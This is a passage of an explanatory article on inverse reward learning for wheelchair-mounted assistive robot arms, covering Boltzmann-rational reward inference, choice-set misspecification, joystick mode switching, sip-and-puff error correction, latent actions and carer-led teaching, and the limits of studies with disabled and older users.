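# Inverse reward learning for assistive robots, and its limits with inexperienced, older and disabled users

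## What inverse reward learning is and what it assumes about the user

Inverse reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The person might steer a robot through a task, push its arm aside or pick the better of two motions. The robot then searches for a reward function that would explain this behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores the robot's motions by how well they serve the person, and the robot uses it to plan motions that score well. When the behaviour is a demonstration, most papers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

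Much work on assistive robots has long focused on arms mounted on powered wheelchairs, which help people with little use of their own arms to eat, groom themselves and fetch things. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the Kinova Jaco as the most widely deployed example. The Jaco is a carbon-fibre arm with six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a three-finger gripper.

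A user who operates such an arm steers every motion, usually with a joystick, every time they make a cup of tea. A user who teaches it steers it through the task a few times so that the robot can later do it alone. A mistake during teaching can therefore affect more than one cup, because the robot may repeat it from then on.

The goal of an assistive task is often clear, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) observes, but people differ in how they want it done, so much of what a user has to teach the robot is these preferences. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of robot assistance for people with paralysis, looked at how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it is doing and how far away it should stop. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, scores the robot on contact force, speed and the number of separate touches (a person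 with an itch wants a sustained scratch rather than a series of pokes), and weights each by how much the simulated person cares about it. The simulation gives the robot these preferences, but a real robot has to learn them, and do so without taking over more than the user wants. *Improving through Interaction* also cites findings that fully autonomous help can leave people feeling less in control.

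### Why learn a reward when the robot could copy the motion

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behaviour cloning, which trains it to reproduce the demonstrated actions without using a reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a driver to illustrate how this differs from IRL. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL tries to identify what mattered about the driver's route.

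A learned reward function can still be used when the surroundings change, while a copied motion may fail. Suppose a woman teaches her robot arm to bring a mug from a shelf to the tray on her wheelchair, and then moves house. The shelf is now on the other side of the sink, and the copied motion runs into a cupboard door. Suppose the robot had instead learned a reward function that favours reaching the tray, keeping clear of her face and moving slowly near her body. That function can still score every motion the arm could make in the new kitchen. The robot needs a map of the room and a planner, but it doesn't need her to teach it again. The method is meant to let her teach her preferences once and have the robot apply them to other shelves, mugs and kitchens.

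*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) formalizes the weakness of cloning. Its cloned policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation) copies the expert in situations the expert has encountered and chooses among the available actions with equal probability in all others. In a new environment, the result can be "quite meaningless". This policy is deliberately simple. A neural network trained by cloning would extrapolate, sometimes well, but nothing in its training ties the extrapolation to the person's goal.

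The best early evidence that a learned reward can carry over to new tasks is a study of taxi drivers, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, and fitted them to a map of over 300,000 road segments. They assumed that drivers' preferences stayed the same from trip to trip even though the destinations differed, and learned one set of weights for 22 properties of a route, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The weights therefore worked for new destinations, but the test covered only one city, and the drivers were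 professionals who could take any road on the map.

It is harder to say whether rewards carry over in general. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as something researchers believe, and tries to establish when it is true. The difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything can explain any behaviour. In the old kitchen, "stay over the worktop" and "stay away from her face" may have led to the same motions. If the worktop in the new kitchen runs past her head, they lead to different ones, and the robot can't tell from her demonstrations which she meant.

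Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work has shown transfer is possible when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics, where the same actions have different effects. Because expert demonstrations are hard to collect, their method tries to use few of them. It cycles through the available environments to get a reliable first estimate, then picks the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The condition is awkward for a wheelchair user because the method was supposed to spare her from teaching, yet its guarantee depends on her having taught in several different settings.

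### From a demonstration to a belief

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, set out the standard method for a joystick-driven assistive arm. It starts from a trajectory, written $\xi$, which is one complete motion of the robot as a sequence of states and actions. The designer chooses features, properties that the robot can measure on any trajectory: the smallest distance from the user's face, say, or the average speed, or the tilt of a cup. Together they form a list of numbers $\Phi(\xi)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

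$$r_\theta(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The robot is given the features and has to find the weights $\theta$. A large positive weight on distance from the face means the user wants the arm kept well away, and a weight near zero means the user doesn't mind how close it comes.

To learn weights from a demonstration, the robot needs a model of how people with different weights would behave. Nearly all of this work uses the Boltzmann-rational model:

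$$P(\xi \mid r_\theta, \Xi) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r_\theta(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp\big(\beta \, r_\theta(\xi')\big)}$$

Here $\Xi$ is the choice set, all the trajectories that the user could have demonstrated. The numerator grows with the reward of the trajectory the user showed, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every trajectory in $\Xi$. How strongly a demonstration supports a reward function therefore depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other trajectories the user could have shown.

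The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick the better option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the model gives the better one a probability of 99.3% when $\beta = 5$, 73.1% when $\beta = 1$, and 50% when $\beta = 0$. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person always picks the best option, so each demonstration rules out every reward function under which another option in the choice set would have scored higher. Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward, its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

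*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason besides convenience for using the exponential form. If we know only that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann model is the model of their choices that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$.

Bayes' rule then turns the model of the person into a belief about the reward. The robot starts with a prior probability $P(r_\theta)$ for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the likelihood of each of the $N$ demonstrations, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_N$, that the user has given:

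$$b(r_\theta) = \frac{1}{Z} \, P(\xi_1 \mid r_\theta, \Xi) \cdots P(\xi_N \mid r_\theta, \Xi) \, P(r_\theta)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

In an invented example, a robot arm can bring a cup to its user by a direct route (clearance from the face 0, speed 1) or a wide one (clearance 1, speed 0). The robot starts by assigning equal probability to two reward functions. The "careful" one puts a weight of 1 on clearance and none on speed, and the "hurried" one does the reverse. The user then demonstrates the wide route. With $\beta = 5$, the probability of the careful reward rises from 50% to 99.3%. With $\beta = 1$, it rises only to 73%, and reaching 95% takes three such demonstrations in total.

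The choice set might also include a third route, far around the back of the wheelchair, with a clearance of 3 and a speed of 0. The user's hand cannot steer the arm that way, but the robot's model doesn't include this limit. Under that model, a careful person would almost certainly have taken the far route, so when the user takes the wide route, the probability of the careful reward is only 0.7%, again with $\beta = 5$. The demonstration and the formula are the same as before, but the robot now infers that she is in a hurry because the list of routes it assumes she could have taken has changed.

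Entropy, one of two measures used to assess such a belief, measures how uncertain it is. It is 1 bit when the belief is split evenly between two reward functions and 0 when the belief is certain. A belief with low entropy is confident but can still be wrong. In the case above, the belief in the careful reward and the mistaken belief in the hurried one both have an entropy of about 0.06 bits.

Regret measures how much reward the robot loses because of a mistaken belief. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, compute it by letting the robot plan for the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The robot plans once with the belief it reached and once with the belief it would have reached had it known the user's real choice set. Both motions are scored by the user's true reward, and regret is the second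 score minus the first. If the woman in the example is careful, a robot that knew her real choice set would take the far route, which she could not show it, and earn 3. The misled robot takes the direct route and earns 0, so its regret is 3. Regret can also be negative, because the comparison is with a well-informed belief and not perfect behaviour, and a wrong assumption may happen to bring the robot's belief closer to the truth.

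### Where the method came from

By the 1960s, control engineers were working on a version of the problem called inverse optimal control. In machine learning, it goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is the best one. That set is large, and they proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

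*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gets around the ambiguity about which reward the expert is following. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, a form Ng and Russell had already used for problems with too many states to list. The algorithm may never find the expert's true reward function, but it produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert when measured by that reward. The approach of Ziebart and colleagues has a similar guarantee because, at the best-fitting weights, the average features of the model's behaviour match those of the demonstrations. Matching these averages is enough when the demonstrator is a skilled cab driver. But if a user's hand shakes and the arm passes an average of ten centimetres from her face, a robot that matches her averages will also pass at ten centimetres on average. An assistive robot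 often has to do better than its teacher, which these guarantees don't cover.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the idea of assigning probabilities to many reward functions instead of choosing a single best guess. Its method does not require the expert to be infallible. In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, it recovered rewards better than Ng and Russell's method from two kinds of flawed demonstrator, one whose training stopped before it reached the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both demonstrators were programs that carried out their chosen actions without difficulty.

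Ramachandran and Amir modelled the person as choosing one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this distorts the odds, and modelled the person as choosing a whole path instead. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turning. A driver who chooses turn by turn takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the driver chooses among whole paths, each route gets a third. The model of the assistive arm above follows the second approach, so its choice set consists of complete motions. Even in this early work, the designers picked the choice set. For the taxis, Ziebart and colleagues summed only over a smaller class of reasonably good paths, chiefly to save computing time.

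### One model for many kinds of feedback

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about the intended reward, and many users find them laborious to give. Jeon and colleagues argue that the same formula covers most other kinds. In their framework, called reward-rational choice, the robot treats anything the person does as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in proportion to how well each option serves the intended reward. This requires a choice set and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot motion, because the robot can't assign a reward to a push or a sentence until it has been matched to a motion.

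| What the user does | Choice set | Motion that the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | Every motion the user could have shown | The demonstrated motion |
| Compares | The two motions on offer | The one the user picks |
| Corrects by pushing the arm | Every push the user could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there for good, or carrying on |
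| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that would make sense in the setting | All motions that fit the words, each equally likely |

Under this scheme, a robot can infer what a user wants by considering which other instructions the user could have given. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with never moving, but a user who wanted that would have told the robot to stay put. The robot can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own $\beta$, provided that they are conditionally independent given the reward. It can then calculate which kind to ask for next. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best source when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine adjustment.

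Reviewers at NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, at first wondered whether it was mainly a literature review with a tidy framework, but later agreed that it helps in comparing methods. For assistive robots, the framework is useful because it requires the designer to write down the options the user is assumed to be choosing from. In a comparison, the robot shows the user both options, so both are known. With a demonstration or a push, the robot has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues say that a wrong guess can worsen what it infers. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

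One of their proposals is to treat the user's choice among the available kinds of feedback as evidence too. If someone switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, she presumably thought its motion was too bad to correct. This guess can easily be wrong, because a person who cannot reach the arm never had the option of nudging it and may have switched the robot off only because the button was within reach.

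### What the method takes for granted

Apart from the demonstrations themselves, everything in the update comes from the designer, and each part of it carries an assumption about the user.

The sum over $\Xi$ assumes that $\Xi$ is the set of trajectories the user could have produced. According to Jonnavittula and Losey, standard practice is to include every trajectory the robot is physically capable of. This treats every user as an expert operator. In their example, a person tilts a coffee cup because she can't hold the robot arm level, and the robot infers that she wants the cup tilted.

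The exponential form implies that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. With $\beta = 5$, an option that falls short of the best by 1 is about 148 times less likely than the best one, and an option that falls short by 2 is about 22,000 times less likely. But Freedman and colleagues point out that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. A user's weak left side pulls the joystick in the same direction on every attempt, however bad the resulting error is. Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the expert is not exploring, but people do explore in their first hours with an unfamiliar control.

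The weighted sum assumes that the features cover what the user cares about. If no feature measures how often the arm crosses her line of sight to the television, no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to avoid crossing it. The robot may also wrongly attribute the detours she demonstrates to features it does measure. Neural networks can learn a reward from raw input without a list of features, but they tend to need much more data.

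Inverse reward learning therefore assumes that the user can give enough input for the product over demonstrations to identify a reward. The invented example above needed three demonstrations at $\beta = 1$ to choose between two candidates. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their 22 weights to about 1,850 trips, which took no extra effort from the drivers because they were already at work. A wheelchair user has to spend time and strength on each trajectory she demonstrates for her robot.

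Finally, inverse reward learning assumes that the user's preferences do not change. The update gives last month's demonstration the same weight as today's and fits one reward function to both, and Ramachandran and Amir require that the expert's policy not change over time. A user who wants the arm to keep its distance in the first week, and to move faster once she trusts it, gives evidence for two different reward functions. The robot will learn a compromise between them that may not suit her in either week.

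## Why older, disabled and inexperienced people find it hard to demonstrate

The standard method treats every trajectory the robot could make as one the user could have demonstrated. But the user's joystick may be unable to produce the motion she wants. She may be new to the joystick and push it the wrong way. Or she may know exactly what to do, but her hand tires or shakes.

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models a user's knowledge of the interface separately from her physical operation of it. The user decides what the robot should do next, chooses a physical action that she believes will produce it, and attempts that action. The control device may register a slightly different action from the one she intended, which can result from a motor impairment, stress or faulty equipment. A fixed rule in the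 interface then turns the registered action into robot motion. The user's knowledge of this rule improves with practice. If a robot learns only from the arm's final motion, all of these effects are mixed together in its data.

### Steering a whole arm with two axes

A robot's gripper can move along three axes, rotate about three axes, and open and close, so the user has seven things to control. Software works out how to turn the arm's joints, so she doesn't have to steer them one by one. But a two-axis joystick only moves forward and back and from side to side, so she can't use it to control all seven things at once.

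The usual solution is mode switching. In each mode the joystick controls some of the gripper's movements, and the user presses a button to change modes. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) used four modes with a two-axis joystick. One mode moves the gripper horizontally, another raises it and rolls the wrist, another turns and tilts the wrist, and the last moves the fingers. People who cannot use their hands face the same restriction. The chin joystick in *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* also has two axes.

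Cutting and picking up one bite of tofu takes four changes of mode, provided the user never overshoots. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who lines up the fork above the tofu in one mode, tilts it for cutting in another and lowers it in a third. She then returns to the tilting mode to straighten the fork, and to the lowering mode to stab the piece she has cut.

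For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a JACO arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Basic tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on their carers, and they had to concentrate hard to remember which mode the arm was in. Staff at the manufacturer, Kinova, agreed that forgetting the mode could be "a real nightmare".

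Herlant and her co-authors then timed six able-bodied people, aged 21 to 34, as they used a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Their joystick also twisted, which gave it a third axis and reduced the number of modes to three. Even so, the participants spent 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still. Over about half an hour they changed modes more than 100 times on average, and they didn't get significantly faster at it. One of the JACO users still complained of too many movements after more than three years, so practice evidently doesn't remove the problem.

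In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues isolated the effect of a device's control rules. They tested a joystick, a head array (switches that users operate with their heads) and a sip-and-puff device, which responds to breath through a straw. They also tested the joystick and the head array with the more restrictive rules of the sip-and-puff device. People performed worse with both under these rules, although the physical devices had not changed.

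### How the device shows up in a demonstration

Modes make some motions impossible. In the four-mode system, a user cannot lower a cup while moving it sideways, so she moves it across and then down. If the robot's model assumes she could have taken a diagonal path, it may infer that she wants to keep the cup high above the table for as long as possible. The pauses can also lead to wrong inferences. If the arm stands still for 17.4% of a demonstration, its average speed is 17.4% below its average speed while moving, and a model that scores average speed may infer that she prefers slow motion.

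A slip can also look like a choice. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, which describes an interface for people with profound motor deficits, explains mode errors, in which the user gives the right command in the wrong mode. A push meant to lower a cup may tilt it instead, and the recording then contains a tilt the user didn't intend.

A student poster by Weinstein-Raun and Herlant, *Intent Prediction in Robotic Teleoperation Tasks Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warned that a robot using inverse reward learning might learn something about the interface instead of the task. They planned to collect two sets of demonstrations of an arm pressing buttons. In one, all the buttons would face the same way, so the user could press them without rotating the gripper. In the other, the buttons would face different ways, so the user would have to change modes to rotate it. Comparing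 the two sets could show how the modes affect a person's behaviour, but the researchers were still gathering the data when the poster came out.

Herlant and her co-authors later ran a simpler experiment that shows the effect in people's choice of route. They asked 15 online participants to steer a dot around obstacles, using one mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. Changing modes took no time, one second or two seconds. One map offered both a short route through a tunnel and a longer one around the obstacles. When changing modes was instant, nearly everyone took the tunnel. With a one-second delay, some people went around because the longer route needed fewer changes.

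The experimenters did not try to learn a reward from these routes, but a robot that did could learn the wrong one. Suppose the tunnel takes 10 seconds of movement and four changes of mode, and the detour takes 14 seconds of movement and one change. If each change takes two seconds, the tunnel takes 18 seconds in total and the detour 16, so a user in a hurry takes the detour. A robot that ignores the changes sees her choose a 14-second route over a 10-second one, and may infer that she wants to keep away from obstacles. It would then take the detour when moving on its own, even though it has no modes to change.

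The designer can correct this error because they know how the device works. Herlant and colleagues modelled people as taking the quickest route to the goal, including the time for mode changes. On the three maps, participants were in the mode that this model recommended 93%, 73% and 91% of the time. A reward learner could use the same kind of model to work out which detours were caused by the joystick. It would have to measure how much effort a mode change takes for each user, though, since pressing a button can be far harder for one person than for another.

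Helping the user to steer can also affect the demonstration. When the dot changed modes automatically, 13 able-bodied participants preferred this to changing modes by hand, but they also seemed to adjust their paths to get as much help as possible. A robot that learned from those paths would learn partly from the effects of its own assistance.

### Teaching the robot a simpler joystick

Instead of automating the changes of mode, Losey and colleagues got rid of the modes. They recorded movements of a seven-joint arm during the tasks it would later help with, and trained a neural network to compress each movement into two numbers and then rebuild it. The part that does the rebuilding, the decoder $\phi$, receives the two numbers $z$ and the current situation $c$, such as the position of the arm, and returns a movement of the whole arm:

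$$a_h = \phi(z, c)$$

The user supplies $z$, called a latent action, by pushing a two-axis joystick. Because the decoder also uses the situation, the same push can move the fork towards a plate at one moment and cut the tofu at another. In a simulation of an arm tracing a wave, networks that used the situation had between 1% and 4% of the error of a standard linear method, while networks that did not use it did no better than the linear method.

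In two of their tests with people, the researchers combined latent actions with shared autonomy, in which the robot guesses the user's goal and helps her reach it:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$$

Here $a_r$ is the robot's own movement towards the likely goal, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the final motion comes from the robot.

Each of the four studies had ten or eleven non-disabled participants. In the simplest, ten people steered a fork to a marshmallow of their choice and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. They were faster and used the joystick less than people using the best older assistance method, but the figures for the older methods came from a different group in an earlier dataset. In the next study, eleven people made a mock apple pie by adding eggs, flour and an apple to a bowl and stirring. Latent actions were quicker and took less effort than direct control of the gripper,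 but participants had no clear preference for them. In another study, ten students cut tofu and assembled a dessert, and were fastest when they had both latent actions and shared autonomy.

The remaining study addressed people's disagreement about what pushing a joystick to the right should do. Participants watched a few sample motions and showed which way they would push the joystick to produce each one. The robot inferred the rest of each person's mapping by assuming, for example, that opposite pushes should undo each other. All ten participants used this personal mapping and two simpler ones, and they completed the tasks faster with the personal one.

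The researchers also tested the system with two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, who needed help with eating and had used robot arms for three and two years respectively. Because of the pandemic, they steered the laboratory's arm from home with an on-screen joystick while watching it through two cameras. Each cut a slice of tofu and made a dessert by stabbing a marshmallow, scooping it through icing and dipping it in sprinkles. The dessert took each man more than five minutes with a control scheme close to his usual one, but less than two with latent actions and shared autonomy. One found the joystick directions a little confusing at first but "really, really intuitive" after a minute or two.

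That is a large gain, although it comes from two people and we don't know how much the latent actions and the shared autonomy each contributed for them. But the men were steering the robot, not teaching it. The decoder needs demonstrations before it can work, and Losey and colleagues suggest that a carer could provide them by moving the arm by hand, or that the user could do so with the ordinary modes. If the user wants a task that the robot has never seen, she has to go back to the ordinary modes. The method therefore makes familiar tasks easier to perform but doesn't ease the hardest part of teaching new ones.

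Collecting demonstrations through latent actions would also make it harder to learn a user's reward, because the decoder restricts the motions she can make. In the marshmallow study, the decoder kept the fork within a region above the plate because the training motions had stayed there. A user's demonstration would stay there too, whether or not she cared about that region. Shared autonomy adds movement toward the goal the robot infers. To learn her preferences, the robot would have to compare her demonstration with the motions the decoder allowed and subtract the movement it had added.

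### What practice can change

Some demonstrations are poor because the user is new to the task. Comparing control devices gives an idea of how much inexperience matters, because some devices take longer to learn than others. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared kinesthetic teaching with a virtual reality controller, whose movements the arm follows, and a SpaceMouse, a small device that lets the user control all six movements of the gripper with one hand. The 12 participants were computer science and engineering students aged 19 to 29. Six rated themselves experts at training robots, and the others had little or no experience. Everyone practised until they felt confident, then gave five successful demonstrations with each device on two tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning a glass upside down.

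Participants needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching than with the other methods. They also found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but physically the hardest. Most would have chosen one of the other methods for collecting demonstrations on a large scale.

The novices' demonstrations were so noisy, and varied so much from person to person, that the researchers left them out of their analysis of data quality. The novices were young engineering students who had practised for as long as they wanted. Their demonstrations had all succeeded, but a successful demonstration can still be a poor guide to how the person wants the task done.

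The researchers compared how well robots learned from each device, using 300 demonstrations per task from one person who had practised equally with all three. The robots copied the motions without inferring a reward. Those trained on kinesthetic demonstrations did best at opening the drawer and turning the glass, but did worse at pressing the top of a sanitizer bottle. When a person pushes a passive arm down, the recording shows where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed, and replaying it produced jerky motions. Mixing in some virtual reality demonstrations helped with the drawer and the glass. Robots trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded at turning the glass 75% of the time, compared with 70% for those trained on 100 kinesthetic ones.

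Many users of assistive arms, though, cannot use kinesthetic teaching, the method that took these students the least practice. It requires the user to hold a robot arm and move it, and a person who can do that easily might not need an assistive arm.

Practice can help novices who are able to use it. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, cite a 2024 study by Aliasghari and colleagues in which non-experts became better at kinesthetic teaching over several sessions. They also build on two of their own studies on how to train teachers. The 2023 study looked at training before the first demonstration. People tried to break a household task into skills the robot could learn, then watched videos of an expert dividing it up and teaching each skill. This improved how they divided up unfamiliar tasks,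 without an expert there to correct them.

The more recent one, from 2026, concerned feedback during teaching. A large AI model gives feedback on whether the planned skills will work for other tasks. The user can also watch the real robot try out what it has learned, or watch a virtual one in an augmented reality headset, where mistakes do no damage. This feedback is meant to address a problem that no joystick can solve, because a person can steer the robot perfectly and still teach it a skill that works on only one shelf.

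Practice also affects how a robot should interpret demonstrations. To simulate users who learned during a task, Losey and colleagues raised $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option, steadily from zero. The standard update keeps it fixed. Suppose the woman with the cup wants the wide route, but takes the direct one by mistake on her first day and the wide one a week later. If the robot uses $\beta = 5$ for both demonstrations, they cancel out and the probability that she is careful stays at 50%. If it uses $\beta = 1$ for the first day and $\beta = 5$ for the second, the probability rises to 98%. However, the robot needs evidence that she has improved, and a user with a progressive illness may be getting worse.

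### When the body changes the command

A sip-and-puff device is often the only option for people with severe motor impairments. Its four commands are a hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff and a soft puff. Gopinath and colleagues used two of them to move a robot forwards and backwards, and the other two to change modes. Regulating breath is difficult, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw makes it harder. A soft puff can easily register as a hard one and change the mode instead of moving the robot.

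Their method estimates what the user wanted from what the device registered. Write $a$ for the robot action she wants, $\phi_i$ for the breath she intends and $\phi_m$ for the breath that the device measures. Then:

$$P(a \mid \phi_m) \propto P(a) \sum_{\phi_i} P(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\, P(\phi_i \mid a)$$

The term $P(\phi_i \mid a)$ describes how well she remembers which breath does what, and $P(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)$ describes how often her breath comes out differently from what she intended. The researchers measured both terms for each person. For the first, they showed the person a robot action and asked which breath would produce it. For the second, they showed a command such as "Soft Puff" and asked the person to perform it.

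Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a hard puff changes the mode, and the user remembers this perfectly. At this point in the task, she wants to move forward 90% of the time. The device registers 90% of her hard puffs as hard, but it also registers 30% of her soft puffs as hard. When it registers a hard puff, the weights are $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ for wanting to move forward and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for wanting to change the mode, so there is a 75% chance that she wanted to move forward.

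Ten people tested the system by steering a simulated robot along set paths, 360 trials in all. Without help, they changed modes up to three times as often as necessary, even in trials they completed. When the system replaced suspected errors with its estimate of the intended command, they made only the necessary changes, finished sooner and reported a lower workload. Blocking the suspected errors also prevented unnecessary changes but made the trials longer, perhaps because people had to stop and work out what to do. The paper does not state whether any of the ten had a motor impairment.

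Reward learning can use only part of this. The 90% in the example came from knowing what the user was trying to do, and in the experiment the robot knew the path. A robot that is learning her preferences does not have that information. The measurements of her breath are more useful, because she can make a soft puff on request and the robot can measure it without knowing how she likes her tea. A short calibration of this kind, done before she starts teaching, could identify which errors the robot should expect. It would need repeating, since her breath control may be worse by the evening.

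Some people cannot give enough commands for a system to correct. In *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation* (2022), participants used a three-axis joystick to move a dot on a screen and change its size. The researchers first checked that everyone could operate the joystick. One participant who had had a stroke still could not complete the tasks because of severely reduced movement in the dominant arm, and another could not finish the session because they needed such long rests. These tasks were much easier than demonstrating a kitchen task several times.

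Some errors by disabled users have causes other than the disability. *HAT* (2022) compared steering a robot by head movements with steering it by clicking in a web interface. Both participants with motor impairments had trouble predicting how far each click would move the robot, but so did two of the participants without impairments. A robot that attributed such errors to the impairments would still expect them after practice or a better display had eliminated them.

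Most evidence about cognition is indirect. The daily JACO users found it tiring to remember which mode was active, and participants in the study by Styler and colleagues found it hard to tell the two wrist modes apart. That study required a minimum score on a cognitive test and excluded people with impaired vision. These rules are reasonable when participants steer a robot arm near their faces, but they also exclude many of the older people who might need one.

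### Disabled people steer robots in these studies, but rarely teach them

The experiments with disabled participants are small, and in nearly all of them the participants are there to operate the robot.

| Study | Disabled participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Herlant and colleagues | Three daily users of a JACO arm | Described their difficulties in interviews |
| Losey and colleagues | Two men who needed help with eating | Steered an arm to cut tofu and make a dessert |
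| Styler and colleagues | Twelve powered-wheelchair users, all new to the arm | Steered an arm to fetch a drink and make popcorn |
| *HAT* | Two people with motor impairments | Steered a mobile robot |

None of these people taught a robot to do something that it then did alone. The evidence on age is even weaker. Most participants in the laboratory studies were young, with an average age of about 24 in three of the four studies of latent actions and about 27 in the other. These studies can show that an interface is awkward for almost anyone, but not how a 75-year-old with arthritis would demonstrate a task, or how many times she could do it before her hand gave out.

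*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why people with severe motor disabilities seldom take part in such research, including recruitment, transport and the resulting small samples. Taking part can also disrupt daily routines. Styler and colleagues recruited 21 people, used the first five to refine the procedure and lost four more to scheduling conflicts or health problems. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues surveyed disabled people, their families and medical professionals online, then tested the physical robot with people who had no motor impairments.

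Non-disabled participants are a doubtful substitute for disabled ones, because the two groups can experience the same control device differently. Fatigue, a drooping eyelid or a squint can change what an eye tracker records, so a tracker that a healthy student finds merely annoying may consistently misread a disabled user's gaze.

### When a carer teaches the robot

When users find it hard to demonstrate a task, someone else can teach the robot. A carer with two working arms can move the robot by hand, and may already know how the user likes things done. Moorman and colleagues designed a study of how well carers can teach in a home, but their paper is a protocol and contains no results.

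The study takes place in the Aware Home, a house that Georgia Tech uses for research. The researchers are recruiting people who care for older adults, whether as professionals such as nurses and therapists or as relatives, friends or neighbours. Participants cannot have a background in robotics or computer science. They will teach household tasks to a pair of JACO robot arms by moving the arms, without a robotics expert there to advise them.

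The full programme has three visits. Carers practise with the instructional videos on the first visit and teach more tasks on the second, with feedback from the AI model, the augmented reality display and the robot's attempts. They choose the tasks themselves on the third. A comparison group skips the first visit so the researchers can see what the early training adds. That group also gets less practice, which could explain part of any difference, so the researchers plan to adjust for the time spent and the number of demonstrations and visits.

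Their robot learns a range of motions from the demonstrations and adjusts them to the positions of objects. It doesn't infer a reward. But if a carer taught a robot that did, it would learn the reward function that best explained her behaviour, including choices she made for her own reasons. She may bring the cup by the direct route because she has another client to visit, or choose a grip that is comfortable from where she is standing. As in the earlier two-route example, one demonstration of the direct route could lead the robot to infer with near certainty that the user is in a hurry. A skilled carer makes this worse, because her motions are clean and consistent, so it is reasonable for the robot to treat them as reliable evidence.

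A conscientious carer would try to show the robot what the user wants, but the robot would learn what the carer believes the user wants. More demonstrations from the same carer would not correct a mistaken belief. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that carers' views can differ from those of the people who will use the robot. The Georgia Tech protocol could not detect such a difference. It measures whether the robot completes the task, how accurately carers predict its performance, and what carers think of the system, but not whether an older person thinks the robot did the task the way they wanted.

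Dividing the teaching between the carer and the user may be better. The carer could show the robot how to open the cupboard and lift the cup, which takes strength and precision, and the user could tell it how close to come and how fast to move. The user might do this by choosing between motions the robot shows her, though a long series of choices is tiring too. The work on latent actions suggests a similar arrangement, with a carer supplying the motions and the user steering among them. In those experiments, however, the researchers supplied the motions, so nobody has yet tested that arrangement with a carer and the person they look after.

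## Learning from a user who cannot keep the cup upright

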